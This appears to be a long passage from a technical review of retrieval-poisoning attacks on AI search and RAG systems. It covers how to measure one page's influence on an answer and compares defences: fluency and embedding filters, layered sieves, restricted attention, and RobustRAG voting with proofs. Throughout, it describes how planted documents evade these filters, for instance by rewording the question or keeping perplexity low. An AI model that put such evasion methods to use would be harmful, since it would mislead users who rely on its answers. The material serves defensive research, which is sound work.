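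Busch-Geertsema and colleagues removed this effect by comparing runs of the same question and subtracting that question's average similarity. They also used a different measure, whether the answers listed the same items in the same order. Moving the third product to first place changes the order but leaves nearly all the words the same. The two studies are therefore compatible. Questions with stable sources tend to have stable answers, but among answers to a single question, sharing more of the visible sources makes little difference to how similar the lists are.

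The low correlations probably understate the effect of retrieval, because ChatGPT, for example, reads many pages it doesn't cite. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also compared websites rather than pages, so two answers that cited Reddit counted as sharing a source even if they relied on different threads.

Retrieval can look much more important when researchers can see the whole set of sources. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, sent 10,000 questions three times each to Reddit Answers, which writes its answers from Reddit posts and lists the posts it used. For questions drawn from large communities, 42 percent of pairs of repeated runs retrieved identical posts, and 90 percent of those pairs had almost identical text. When the posts differed, only one of 8,657 pairs had almost identical text. Reusing stored answers would produce the same pattern, but Goyal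 and colleagues say that Reddit Answers responds to each submission afresh. Their threshold for "almost identical" was also very strict, so answers that missed it could still be similar. The median similarity across all pairs was 0.91, where 1 means the same.

Chen and Koudas tested the writing step separately by giving models fixed product descriptions and asking for a ranking several times. ChatGPT's model put about 88 percent of product pairs in the same order on two identical requests. When the model searched the web for its own evidence, the figure fell to 78 percent. For Gemini's model, it fell from about 95 to 88 percent. These percentages convert the study's Kendall correlations, which compare the order of every pair. Roughly half of the disagreement remained when the sources were fixed. The tests used small models and a limited set of products, so that share could be different in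 other systems. Reddit Answers, for example, seems to add very little variation when it writes.

### Testing whether one page controls an answer

Frequent changes in the sources a chatbot cites don't show that any one source controls its answer. Suppose 30 websites all recommend the same headphones. The chatbot could cite a different three every time and always give the same recommendation, and removing any one of the 30 would barely affect the answer.

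A stable answer may still depend on a single page. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all 200 of their answers. Perplexity never mentioned it and listed the same three other sports in all 100 of its answers. Perplexity's consistency could come from one page that its search always returns, from several pages that agree, or from the model's training. Repeating the question can't show which of these is the cause.

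The number of citations also doesn't show how much an answer depends on any one source. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua in December 2025, an AI Overview stated that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but Grossman and colleagues found that only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained the claim. The post probably determined the answer, though nobody tested whether the answer would change without it.

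To measure a page's effect in a deployed product, a researcher needs repeated runs before and after the page appears. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recommend using many questions, because a change in the answers to one question can easily be ordinary variation. The test also needs control questions that the page can't affect. Each should resemble one of the target questions in subject, in how many pages answer it and in how much its answers vary between runs. If the company introduces a new model or ranking system during the test, the answers to both sets should change. The effect of the page is then

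effect = (target after − target before) − (control after − control before)

For example, suppose a new page recommends a small brand of headphones, and the share of answers that name the brand rises from 10 to 34 percent. Over the same days, the share that name a similar small brand of speakers, which the page doesn't mention, rises from 12 to 18 percent. With the speaker brand as a control, the estimated effect of the page is 24 − 6 = 18 percentage points, rather than 24.

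The researcher should spread the first set of runs over several days, to see whether answers to the two groups of questions were already diverging, and should alternate target and control questions so that both run under the same conditions. With a single question and 50 runs before and 50 after, the margin of error can be as large as 20 percentage points. With 100 target questions and 100 controls, each run ten times before and ten times after, random variation leaves a margin of up to about 6 points, and differences between the questions would add to that.

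Researchers should choose at random which questions get a page, because publishers tend to write about subjects that are already attracting attention. A company that plans to publish 200 help pages could randomly choose 100 to publish first and use the questions for the other 100 as controls. This would also avoid putting false text on the web. The researchers should record whether the system retrieves or cites each new page, so they can tell whether a page had little effect because the system rarely retrieved it or because it changed the answer little once retrieved. A positive result would apply only to the page as written, together with any copies other sites made during the test.

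A researcher can test whether an existing answer depends on an old page by having that page removed, but not by adding a new one. The page's owner would have to hide it from search engines for a few weeks while the researcher repeats the target and control questions. Some systems keep using deleted pages for days, so the runs should continue until the page has disappeared from the search results. If the answer then changes, and the original answer returns when the page does, it depended on that page. If the answer stays the same, another page or the model's memory may have been enough to support it.

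## Filters and sceptical models: defences without a guarantee

Hiding a page for a few weeks can reveal whether an answer depends on it, but an operator can't do that for every page before users see the answers. Most defences instead try to recognise a bad passage when the system retrieves it. Some discard passages that look suspicious, and others train or instruct the model to rely on them less. Any bad passage these defences miss can change the answer as much as it could in ordinary RAG.

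Such a defence can stop many attacks, but it doesn't cap influence. In the earlier formula for worst-case influence, a filter only restricts x to texts that pass. If one of those texts is powerful, the worst case stays high, however many others the filter stops. An attacker with a copy of the filter can also test drafts before submitting one. If the filter catches nine drafts in ten, the attacker needs about ten, on average, to find one that passes.

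### Fluency tests

Some early attacks used algorithms that swapped words until a passage matched a query, which often produced gibberish. A perplexity filter looks for such text by measuring how badly a language model predicts it. For a passage of n tokens w₁ to wₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 30 means the model's prediction of each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. The filter discards passages whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

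*SilentRetrieval*, the May 2026 study of fluent planted documents, shows how quickly this test became outdated. Genuine passages from Natural Questions had an average perplexity of 28, and a threshold of 50 flagged nearly 5 percent of them. The same threshold caught 94 percent of the texts from an attack that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023, which averaged 847. It caught 9 percent of the new attack's texts, which averaged 32, so the filter did little better than flagging passages at random. The new attack keeps perplexity low by rejecting any draft that scores above 50.

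An attacker can also get fluent text by asking a language model for it. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech added promotional sentences to 300 snippets of user-generated content and compared them with 300 genuine snippets of the same length. The altered snippets were more fluent on all three measures tested, so a perplexity filter would have discarded real people's comments and kept the advertising. Reversing the filter to discard the more fluent text wouldn't help much, because the best of the three measures would pick out the altered snippet from a pair only about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It would also penalise people who write well.

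Other studies had similar results. In *CamoDocs* (2026), every attack still succeeded more than 60 percent of the time against a perplexity filter. The researchers had set a lenient threshold, the highest perplexity of any genuine document, to avoid false alarms. Rephrasing the user's question before the search, another defence that needs little computation, did no better. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), rephrased questions still retrieved the planted documents more than 93 percent of the time.

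### Outliers among embeddings

A fluent passage may still have an unusual embedding, the vector that represents its meaning. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard test, measures how far a vector lies from the average of normal documents, relative to how much those documents vary in that direction. In *SilentRetrieval*, it flagged 72 percent of the 2023 attack's texts but only 32 percent of the new ones, which was still better than the perplexity filter.

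The documents easiest to detect this way may also be the least harmful. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, wrote five false documents for each question and compared the one closest to the genuine passages with the one farthest away. The closest ones succeeded more often with all three models they tested. In ordinary RAG the difference was only 3 to 5 percentage points, but it favours an attacker who imitates the genuine passages.

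### A three-layer sieve

If each test misses something, a defender can combine several. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, built a sieve with three layers:

- The first layer converts the retrieved documents into vectors with a second embedding model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
- The second layer compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each document and discards documents that nearly repeat it, as PoisonedRAG's texts do.
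- The third layer has a language model answer the question from memory and discard documents that contradict its answer, unless they give evidence of a real change.

The researchers planted five PoisonedRAG texts per question in a system that retrieved 50 documents. The first two layers cut attack success from 67 to 3 percent on Natural Questions, from 87 to 14 percent on HotpotQA and from 64 to 4 percent on MS MARCO. On Natural Questions, accuracy recovered from 33 to 74 percent, close to the 76 percent achieved without an attack.

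Nearly all of this protection came from the second layer, which alone reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions to 4 percent. It worked because the planted texts began by repeating the question. When Munir and colleagues had the attacker reword the question instead, almost all the planted texts still reached the top 50, and the second layer caught practically none of them. The attack then succeeded against the first two layers 32 percent of the time on Natural Questions and 44 percent on HotpotQA.

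Turning on the third layer cut the Natural Questions figure to 15 percent and raised accuracy from 43 to 61 percent. But it added 16 to 19 seconds per question to a process that otherwise took about a third of a second. The layer also relies on what the model learned in training, and it produced no judgement on ten questions about later events. It is sensibly designed to keep documents it can't assess, but this means it offers no protection on recent facts, which are one of the main reasons for using retrieval.

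The sieve also failed when the system retrieved only five documents, with attacks succeeding 85 to 93 percent of the time. Munir and colleagues blame unreliable clustering of so few documents. Another likely reason is that five planted texts can fill all five places, and the software uses the unfiltered documents if the layers reject everything. The tests provide little evidence about how well the sieve stops a single planted text, because one text among 50 never succeeded even without the sieve.

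*TriShieldRAG* (2026), which presents another layered defence, did test that case. With one hostile document among five, attacks succeeded on 13 percent of 100 questions, and the study concludes that its layers don't reliably handle single-document attacks. It had not yet tested CorruptRAG's text, which describes the correct answer as outdated.

### The strongest stack against a fluent document

*SilentRetrieval* tested a different combination of defences against one planted document per question. Without defences, the attack succeeded 57.5 percent of the time on Natural Questions. Combining keyword and embedding search and adding a reranker lowered this to 41.5 percent. The larger reductions required voting as well as filtering. The model answers from each passage separately, and the system takes the majority answer. With five passages, all the defences together cut the success rate to 25.6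 percent but raised the delay to 6 times the original. With ten passages, the success rate was 21.3 percent and the delay was 11 times the original.

The attack may not have caused all of that 21.3 percent. A separate test without defences used documents that were adjusted for retrieval but contained no false claim, and the scoring still counted the attacker's answer in 21.3 percent of cases. Another variant contained the claim but reached the top ten less often, and it scored only 14.7 percent, so the background rate is unclear. The main model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, is also small and old. The comparison between defences is more informative than the exact figure, and it shows that search and reranking alone left most of the attack's success intact.

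### Stopping passages from affecting one another

A hostile passage can change how a language model interprets the genuine passages after it, because the model uses attention, a mechanism that lets its calculation for each token draw on earlier tokens. For example, the model's internal representation of a genuine fifth passage may reflect a false passage among the first four.

Dekel and colleagues blocked this route. In their method, tokens in a passage can draw on the operator's instructions and on earlier tokens in the same passage, but not on other passages. Tokens in the question and the answer can still draw on everything. The method requires no retraining, only a change to the mask, the table that specifies which tokens may draw on which.

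They put one or two hostile documents directly into sets of five and asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 1,000 questions from each dataset. For comparison, they tried a prompt that instructs the model to identify reliable evidence, and RAGDefender, a filter that looks for hostile documents by their similarity to one another. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Defence | Natural Questions, one hostile | Natural Questions, two hostile | HotpotQA, one hostile | HotpotQA, two hostile |
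|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 52 | 68 | 77 |
| Prompt to judge evidence | 38 | 47 | 64 | 74 |
| RAGDefender | 33 | 19 | 70 | 32 |
| Restricted attention | 17 | 39 | 41 | 63 |
| Restricted attention and RAGDefender | 17 | 16 | 50 | 28 |

Restricted attention worked best against one hostile document and much less well against two. RAGDefender worked better against two than against one, presumably because two texts written for the same false answer resemble each other and a single text has no such match. It did better against a single text when the system retrieved ten documents, cutting the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 66 to 25 percent. On Natural Questions, combining the defences worked against both one and two hostile documents. On HotpotQA, adding RAGDefender made restricted attention less effective against a single document, perhaps because RAGDefender removed genuine passages.

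Accuracy rose by much less than attack success fell. On Natural Questions with one hostile document, attack success fell by 24 points, but accuracy rose by only 4, from 33 to 37 percent. In many of the cases where the attack no longer succeeded, the model must have given a different wrong answer or none. The restriction also reduced accuracy when there was no attack, until the researchers briefly trained the model further. Applying the restriction requires control over the model's internal calculations, so a company that rents a model through an API can't use it.

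With restricted attention, the model still draws on all the passages at once when it writes the answer, and nothing limits how much it draws on any one of them. A passage's claim that the other sources are out of date can no longer alter the model's representation of those sources, but it can still affect the answer directly.

### Teaching models to judge evidence

A model that could recognise bad evidence would make many of these filters unnecessary. Prompting models to do this has worked poorly so far. The prompt in the table lowered attack success by only 3 to 5 points. In *SilentRetrieval*, a GPT-4 filter flagged 89 percent of the 2023 attack's texts but only 14 percent of the fluent ones.

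Training has also produced small gains. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,300 questions whose search results mixed sound evidence with false summaries, outdated facts and planted instructions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer that used none of the bad material, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for adopting the bad material. In the better of two training runs, the share of responses that adopted bad material fell from 72.6 to 68.9 percent, a change that wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Training didn't make the model less likely to follow planted instructions.

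Those adoption rates are probably too high, because the scoring could count a bad phrase as adopted when the model only mentioned it in its reasoning. The results also come from a small model and a short training run, so they are weak evidence of what a leading developer could achieve.

A model can recognise that a source is dubious and still act on it. *Beyond Belief* (2026) asked models to rate the credibility of false notices, then observed whether they carried out the requests in them. In one set of tests, four open models carried out 93 to 99 percent of the requests, and their ratings didn't predict which ones they would refuse. Asking for a rating first made most models less likely to take harmful actions. Operators could easily add this question, but a model will look safer in tests that include it than it would be in use without it.

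Ranking doubtful pages lower is a milder remedy, but it appears to do little for research agents. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that agents adopted misleading conclusions 66 percent of the time when the misleading results came first and 65 percent when they came last.

### The Cornell tests on research agents

Zhang and colleagues tried to protect agents that use the open web to write long reports. Their bluntest measure was to block eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from the search results of one such agent, Co-STORM. This stops an attack that depends on editing pages on those sites. The agent didn't search for replacements, so the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2.

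Blocking had a tiny effect on measured quality. A language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score was 4.30 out of 5 before the block and 4.26 after it. Zhang and colleagues say that such scores mainly reflect how well the agent's model writes and are insensitive to the loss of first-hand experience. This is a fair objection, since a grader is unlikely to detect the absence of a useful Reddit comment it never saw. But it also leaves the study with little measured evidence for its statement that blocking degrades reports. A better test would ask people whether the reports had solved their problem, such as how to cancel their Xfinity service.

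Blocking would also have missed Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking, which was on his personal website. It may do more harm to other agents, such as OmniThink, which retrieves only about six pages per question, nearly a quarter of them user-generated.

A less drastic option is to have a language model screen each snippet. Zhang and colleagues calculated that screening only user-generated pages would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of model calls, and screening every page would add 33 to 61 percent. They didn't measure how many planted sentences the screening would catch. Screening could easily remove honest comments too, because real people also recommend brands.

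Their last test looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. For each successful attack, they compared the altered report with a clean report on the same question. The similarity in meaning averaged 0.86 to 0.89 across the three agents, where 1 means identical. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80, so the altered reports looked normal by this measure.

This comparison exaggerates how well the altered reports blend in, because the clean pairs mostly answered different questions, such as how to cancel Xfinity and how to reach its support line, and would be less alike anyway. Comparing clean reports on the same question would be a stricter test. Still, one extra recommendation changes little in a long report, and an operator wouldn't normally have a clean copy to compare it with.

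### The case for filters

Filters have several advantages. They can be fast; the first two layers of TRIS take about 12 milliseconds per question. Most act before the model writes, so they work equally well whatever the length of the answer, whereas votes are hardest to count when answers are long. They can also be very effective against known attacks. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports average attack success of 0.8 to 8 percent on three datasets, while discarding no more than 10 percent of genuine passages. In its comparison with other defences, however, the attacker planted three or five texts per question, and a group may be easier to spot than a single text.

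Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, offer a deeper argument for filtering. If one passage out of ten overrides the other nine, the answer must depend on it unusually heavily, and that dependence should be visible inside the model however natural the text looks. Their filter has the model write an answer and adds up the attention that the answer's tokens pay to each passage. Each passage's share is

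shareᵢ = attention to passage i / total attention to all passages

Genuine passages tend to have similar shares. If the shares vary too much, the filter removes the passage with the largest one. With one hostile passage in ten, the filter reduced average attack success to between 5 and 7 percent on three sets of questions. Without protection, attack success reached 88 percent in the worst case. The filter also lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points when there was no attack.

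Filtering by attention comes closest to filtering by influence itself. Removing every passage above a limit would cap influence only if attention measured influence exactly. Choudhary and colleagues say that it doesn't, and they call attention a proxy that they don't claim measures cause and effect. They also assume that the genuine passages agree and that at least two of them support the right answer. Otherwise, the filter may remove the only correct passage.

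They then attacked their own filter, which few designers do. An algorithm rewrote the hostile passage to produce the false answer while keeping the attention shares even, and it succeeded up to 35 percent of the time. Each test covered only 20 questions per dataset, so that rate is imprecise. The attack needed the model's internals, the exact genuine passages and up to 10,000 seconds (almost three hours) of computing per question. That much computing would deter someone who wants to corrupt thousands of answers but not a seller trying to win one popular product search, though a seller would rarely have access to a commercial model's internals.

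Adapting to other filters takes much less work. Against TRIS's second layer, the attacker only had to reword a question. In *SilentRetrieval*, an attacker who knew which reranker the system used raised the success rate from 46.8 to 51.2 percent, but preparing each document took 42 minutes instead of 15. Against keyword search and reranking together, the success rate rose from 41.5 to 44.1 percent. The filters kept most of their value because these gains are modest, but the attacker spends the extra time only once per document, while the operator runs the filter on every search.

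Xu and colleagues found that few published defences had been evaluated against attackers who knew how the defences worked, and that many look for abnormal text although newer attacks produce text that fits in. *RAGuard* (2026), for example, reports eliminating attacks in its own experiments, but lists testing against PoisonedRAG as the most important next step. A defence's success against existing attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

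A filter can, however, be combined with another defence. Choudhary and colleagues ran their filter before a voting method that limits how much each passage can affect the answer. The combination gave more correct answers and fewer successful attacks than voting alone in all 18 of their comparisons.

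## Separating passages and counting votes

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, was the first defence of this kind to come with a proof. Ordinary RAG joins all the retrieved passages into one input, but RobustRAG keeps them apart. It works in three steps:

1. It splits the retrieved passages into groups. In the basic version, each passage is a group of its own.
2. It has the model answer the question from each group alone, or reply "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
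3. It combines the answers under a rule that gives every group a limited weight.

When each of ten passages is in its own group, one hostile passage can corrupt only one of the ten answers. It may contain the claim that all other sources are out of date, as CorruptRAG's text does, but the model's input includes no other sources at that point. The combining step is harder to secure because a corrupted answer can contain any text. Xiang and colleagues designed separate combining rules for multiple-choice questions, short answers and longer texts.

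### Nine honest votes and one hostile vote

For a multiple-choice question, each passage's answer counts as one vote, and the system gives the answer with the most votes. Suppose a malicious passage enters the top ten and pushes out the lowest-ranked passage. It can't change the votes of the nine benign passages that remain, because the model reads each passage separately.

Suppose those nine votes split 5–3–1 among Everest, K2 and Kangchenjunga. The attacker's best move is to add a vote for K2, which brings it to four, and Everest still wins. Rewording the attacker's passage can't change this, because each passage gets one vote whatever it contains. If the nine votes split 5–4 between Everest and K2, the attacker's vote makes it 5–5. The answer then depends on how the system breaks ties, so Everest isn't guaranteed to win.

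In general, let a be the leading answer's votes from honest passages, b the runner-up's and h the number of hostile passages. The leading answer is safe if

a − b > h

After the attack, the leader still has at least a votes, and every other answer has at most b + h. Since b + h is less than a, the leader still wins.

An attacker who edits a page that the system already retrieves is more dangerous, because the edit removes an honest vote as well as adding a hostile one. To be safe, the leading answer's margin among the original ten votes then has to exceed 2h. One edit can turn a 6–4 split into a tie, but it can only reduce a 6–3–1 split to 5–4–1, so the leading answer still wins. The Cornell attack on Reddit threads was of this type.

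Certified accuracy is the share of test questions for which researchers can prove that the system answers correctly no matter what a stated number of hostile passages contain. Computing it requires the honest passages and the right answer, so an operator can't compute it for a live question. The operator can instead make the weaker check of whether the winner leads by more than h among all ten votes, including the hostile ones. If it does, the honest passages alone would have chosen the same winner, because removing the h hostile votes can't close the gap.

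### Voting on keywords

Open questions have no fixed list of options. "Everest", "Mount Everest" and "The highest mountain is Everest" are the same answer, but a simple vote would count them as three. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, mainly nouns, names, numbers and adjectives, along with phrases made of neighbouring keywords. It then counts how many answers contain each keyword or phrase, so an answer that repeats "Fuji" a hundred times adds only one to the count for "Fuji".

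The system keeps every keyword whose count reaches a threshold:

threshold = min(αn, β)

Here n is the number of passages that produced an answer other than "I don't know", and the operator chooses α and β. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues used α = 0.2 and β = 3. With ten answering passages the threshold is min(2, 3) = 2, so one malicious passage can't add a keyword that no other passage's answer contains. The system sorts the surviving keywords alphabetically so that an attacker can't influence their order. The model then answers the question from the keywords alone.

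The attacker can still control whether the model receives words that appear in exactly one honest answer. Suppose seven honest passages answer Everest, one K2 and one Kangchenjunga. The keyword list always includes "Everest" and never includes "Fuji". But a hostile passage can raise "K2", "Kangchenjunga", both or neither to a count of two, so the model may receive any of four lists. To certify the question, the researchers run the model on all four and check that every output contains the right answer. The number of lists doubles with each word the attacker can add, and the researchers count the question as a failure if there are more than 15 such words.

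The formula gives much less protection when few passages answer the question, because Xiang and colleagues lower the threshold to keep the system from discarding every keyword. With five answering passages, the threshold is 1, so a word that appears only in the hostile passage is kept. The published certification procedure lists only words that occur in honest answers and doesn't check for thresholds this low. Unless the software makes that check, the certified figures for keyword voting could be somewhat too high.

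### Voting word by word

A list of keywords is a poor basis for a biography, because it doesn't preserve which date belongs to which event. For longer texts, RobustRAG combines the passages each time it writes a token. The model computes the probability of every possible next token from the question, one passage and the response so far. It repeats this for each passage, and the system adds up the results:

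total(t) = Σᵢ P(t | question, passage i, response so far)

Each passage adds at most 1 to a token's total, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the highest total exceeds the next highest by more than a setting called η, the system writes the token with the highest total. Otherwise it writes a fallback token, the one the model would choose without any passages. Many tokens need no evidence, since a model can usually complete a phrase such as "was born in" by itself.

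Let g be the top token's lead when only the honest passages count. The h hostile passages can raise or lower that lead by at most h, which gives three cases:

- **g > η + h.** The lead stays above η whatever the attacker does, so the system always writes the top token.
- **|η − h| < g ≤ η + h.** The attacker may be able to push the lead down to η or below, so the system writes either the top token or the fallback. It can't write a rival token, which would have to overtake the top one by more than η. A rival can lead by at most h − g, which is less than η.
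- **0 < g ≤ η − h.** No token can lead by more than η, so the system always writes the fallback.

For any other lead, the attacker might be able to insert a token of their choice, so the proof fails. With one hostile passage and η = 0, the setting for short answers, only the first case can occur, so the top token must lead by more than 1 at every step for the proof to hold. With η = 4, the cautious setting for biographies, every positive lead falls under one of the three cases. An attacker with a single hostile passage can then never insert a token of their choice, but the text relies more on the model's memory.

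Whenever the attacker can choose between the top token and the fallback, the certification has to follow both continuations. The possible responses form a branching tree, and the certified score is the score of the worst response. Some trees for the biographies grew to more than 1,000 responses. For some of these, the researchers scored a random sample of 100, so the resulting scores are estimates, not proven minimums. The method also needs the model's probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues didn't try it on GPT-3.5 because each token would have required separate calls to OpenAI's API.

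### Larger groups

Putting several passages in each group lets the model use them together, but it leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, the last with only one passage. A malicious passage can corrupt one group's vote, which leaves three unaffected votes. The answer is safe only if those three split 3–0, or 2–0 with one "I don't know". Groups of five leave one unaffected vote, so the lead is at most 1 and no answer can be certified. Putting all ten passages in one group is ordinary RAG.

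Grouping also lets an attacker influence which honest passages go together. RobustRAG groups passages that are adjacent in the ranking, so a hostile passage in first place moves every honest passage down by one and changes which passages fall into later groups. The certification therefore tries every position for the hostile passage and keeps the worst result.

In one test, word-by-word voting with one passage per group lowered the short-answer accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, by 7 points. With three passages per group, that loss disappeared and some certified accuracy remained.

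### The 2024 results

Xiang and colleagues tested models from 2023. They took 100 questions from each question-answering set, retrieved ten passages for each question with Google Search, and assumed that one passage was hostile. RealtimeQA contains questions about current events. The table shows some of the results in percent.

| Model and voting rule | Questions | Ordinary RAG, no attack | Voting, no attack | Voting, certified |
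|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, whole answers | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| GPT-3.5, whole answers | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 80 | 76 | 70 |
| Mistral, keywords | RealtimeQA, short answers | 69 | 71 | 38 |
| Mistral, word by word | RealtimeQA, short answers | 69 | 62 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | RealtimeQA, short answers | 65 | 56 | 38 |
| Llama 2, keywords | Natural Questions | 57 | 56 | 31 |
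| Llama 2, word by word | Natural Questions | 57 | 53 | 36 |

Across all the models, certified accuracy was 69 to 71 percent on multiple choice and 26 to 38 percent on short answers. Ordinary RAG has a certified accuracy of zero. With 100 questions per set, each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 points. When there was no attack, voting usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but GPT-3.5 lost 9 points on RealtimeQA's short answers.

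Certified accuracy is a minimum, and the system did much better against actual attacks. With keyword voting, Mistral answered 72 percent of RealtimeQA's short questions correctly under each of two attacks, compared with a certified 38 percent. The true worst case lies between the two figures. Stronger attacks might do more damage, but the proof also fails to certify some questions that no attacker could spoil. The scoring is also lenient, since a short answer counts as correct if it contains the right name, even if it also contains a wrong one.

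Hostile passages can't affect a model that ignores retrieved text, so its accuracy is a useful baseline. Mistral answered 30 percent of Natural Questions correctly from memory. Its certified accuracy with voting was 26 to 29 percent, so voting gave no better a guarantee on those questions than switching retrieval off. Voting did raise accuracy to 61 to 62 percent when there was no attack. The guarantee is most useful for facts the model doesn't already know. On RealtimeQA, Mistral answered only 8 percent of questions correctly from memory, compared with a certified accuracy of 37 to 38 percent with voting.

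Letting the attacker rewrite one of the ten retrieved passages, instead of adding a new one, lowered Mistral's certified accuracy from 71 to 59 percent on multiple choice and from 26–38 percent to 13–28 percent on short answers. These lower figures are the relevant ones for pages that the public can edit. Adding more hostile passages also weakens the guarantee. With three added to the top ten, certified accuracy on multiple choice was still above 50 percent. With five, it has to be zero, because the five remaining passages can't give the correct answer a lead of more than five votes.

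Writing biographies was harder. A language model graded biographies of 50 people from 0 to 100. Mistral scored 59 without retrieval, 78 with ordinary RAG and 65 with keyword voting, so voting lost most of the benefit of retrieval. Its best certified score was 51, lower than its score without retrieval. Llama 2 scored only 20 without retrieval, but word-by-word voting raised that to 71, almost the same as ordinary RAG's 72.

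Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as with ordinary RAG. The ten calculations took less than ten times as long because each processes only one short passage and they can run at the same time.

### Retests on newer models

Later studies included RobustRAG's keyword version in comparisons with their own defences. They measured accuracy under particular attacks and didn't recompute certified accuracy.

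In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) planted one passage with injected instructions among ten. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini with ordinary RAG was right 67 percent of the time without an attack and 31 to 41 percent with one, depending on the hostile passage's position. With voting, it was right 60 percent of the time without an attack and 58 to 59 percent with one. The protection therefore carried over to a newer model, but voting lowered accuracy when there was no attack. The drop was much larger for biographies, where voting scored 61 and ordinary RAG scored 81. Shen and colleagues blame the information that keyword counting throws away. Their criticism carries extra weight because three of RobustRAG's designers, including Xiang, took part in the study.

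Quan, Gao and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *RAGSentinel* (August 2026). They planted one PoisonedRAG text among ten passages and used 100 questions from each question set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Questions | Ordinary RAG, no attack | Voting, no attack | Ordinary RAG, attacked | Voting, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Natural Questions | 71 | 64 | 53 | 69 |
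| Llama 3.1 | Natural Questions | 78 | 67 | 56 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Natural Questions | 69 | 63 | 54 | 58 |
| Mistral | HotpotQA | 73 | 57 | 38 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 | HotpotQA | 76 | 55 | 43 | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 | HotpotQA | 71 | 55 | 35 | 54 |

Some of the voting figures are higher with an attack than without one. A hostile passage is unlikely to have improved the answers, so differences of several points are probably noise.

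Without an attack, voting lowered scores by 16 to 21 points on HotpotQA, compared with 6 to 11 on Natural Questions. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one article, and a model that reads each passage separately can't combine them.

Voting also gave less protection on HotpotQA, where the attacker's answer appeared in 23 to 34 percent of cases, about half the rate for ordinary RAG. On Natural Questions, it appeared in 6 to 18 percent. The threshold formula may explain the difference. If most honest passages can't answer the question alone and the model replies "I don't know", n is small and the hostile passage's keywords pass the threshold with a count of one.

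*TrustRAG* (2025) reports that keyword voting became less accurate as the share of hostile passages grew. With this method, Llama 3.1 answered 54 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly without an attack. When a fifth of the passages were hostile, it gave the right answer to 40 percent of questions and the attacker's answer to 50 percent. When two-fifths were hostile, the figures were 33 and 57 percent. The study also lists results for GPT-4o, but three of them match another model's exactly, which may be a copying error.

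Response times vary widely between studies. Quan and colleagues measured 2.4 to 3.6 seconds per question for RobustRAG and about half a second for ordinary RAG, so RobustRAG took five to seven times as long. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 26 to 27 seconds per answer. Differences in hardware and software probably explain most of that gap, so an operator would need to measure the delay on their own system.

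All the models in these retests date from 2024 or earlier. A stronger model should extract the right answer from uncorrupted passages more consistently, which would widen that answer's lead in the vote and raise certified accuracy. The limit on how much one malicious passage can change the result would stay the same, because it comes from counting votes and doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

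Some newer defences also come with proofs, but their guarantees are different. Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far hostile passages can shift the embedding that their system gives the model. This doesn't limit how much the answer changes, because even a small shift in the embedding might change it a lot. Quan and colleagues prove that their filter removes every hostile document if hostile and honest documents are far enough apart in an encoder's internal representation. The guarantee doesn't hold if an attacker writes a text that breaks this condition. RobustRAG's proof holds regardless of what a hostile passage contains.

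### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, the guarantee for personal records mentioned earlier, limits the effect of one document by adding random noise. *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to RAG so that, for example, a clinic's assistant would not reveal what is in a patient's file. If an answer hardly depends on any one document, it reveals little about that document, and whoever wrote the document has little power over the answer.

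The definition compares two collections, D and D′, that differ in a single document. For every set of possible answers A,

P(answer in A | D) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in A | D′) + δ

ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means a stricter limit. δ is a small allowance for failure, set to 0.0001 in the studies described here. With ε = 1 and δ ignored, one document can multiply an answer's probability by at most e, or about 2.72. It could therefore raise an answer that appears in 5 percent of runs to at most 13.6 percent.

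The inequality also implies an influence cap. Using the earlier definition of influence (half the sum of the changes in all the answers' probabilities), the most that one document can achieve is

cap = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

The table shows how quickly the protection weakens as the budget grows.

| ε | Highest rate for an answer that started at 5% | Influence cap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
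| 0.2 | 6.1% | 10 |
| 1 | 13.6% | 46 |
| 2 | 36.9% | 76 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 91 |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9 |

When ε is 3 or more, the limit on the 5 percent answer comes from applying the inequality to all the other answers together. Their combined probability can't fall below 95 percent divided by e^ε.

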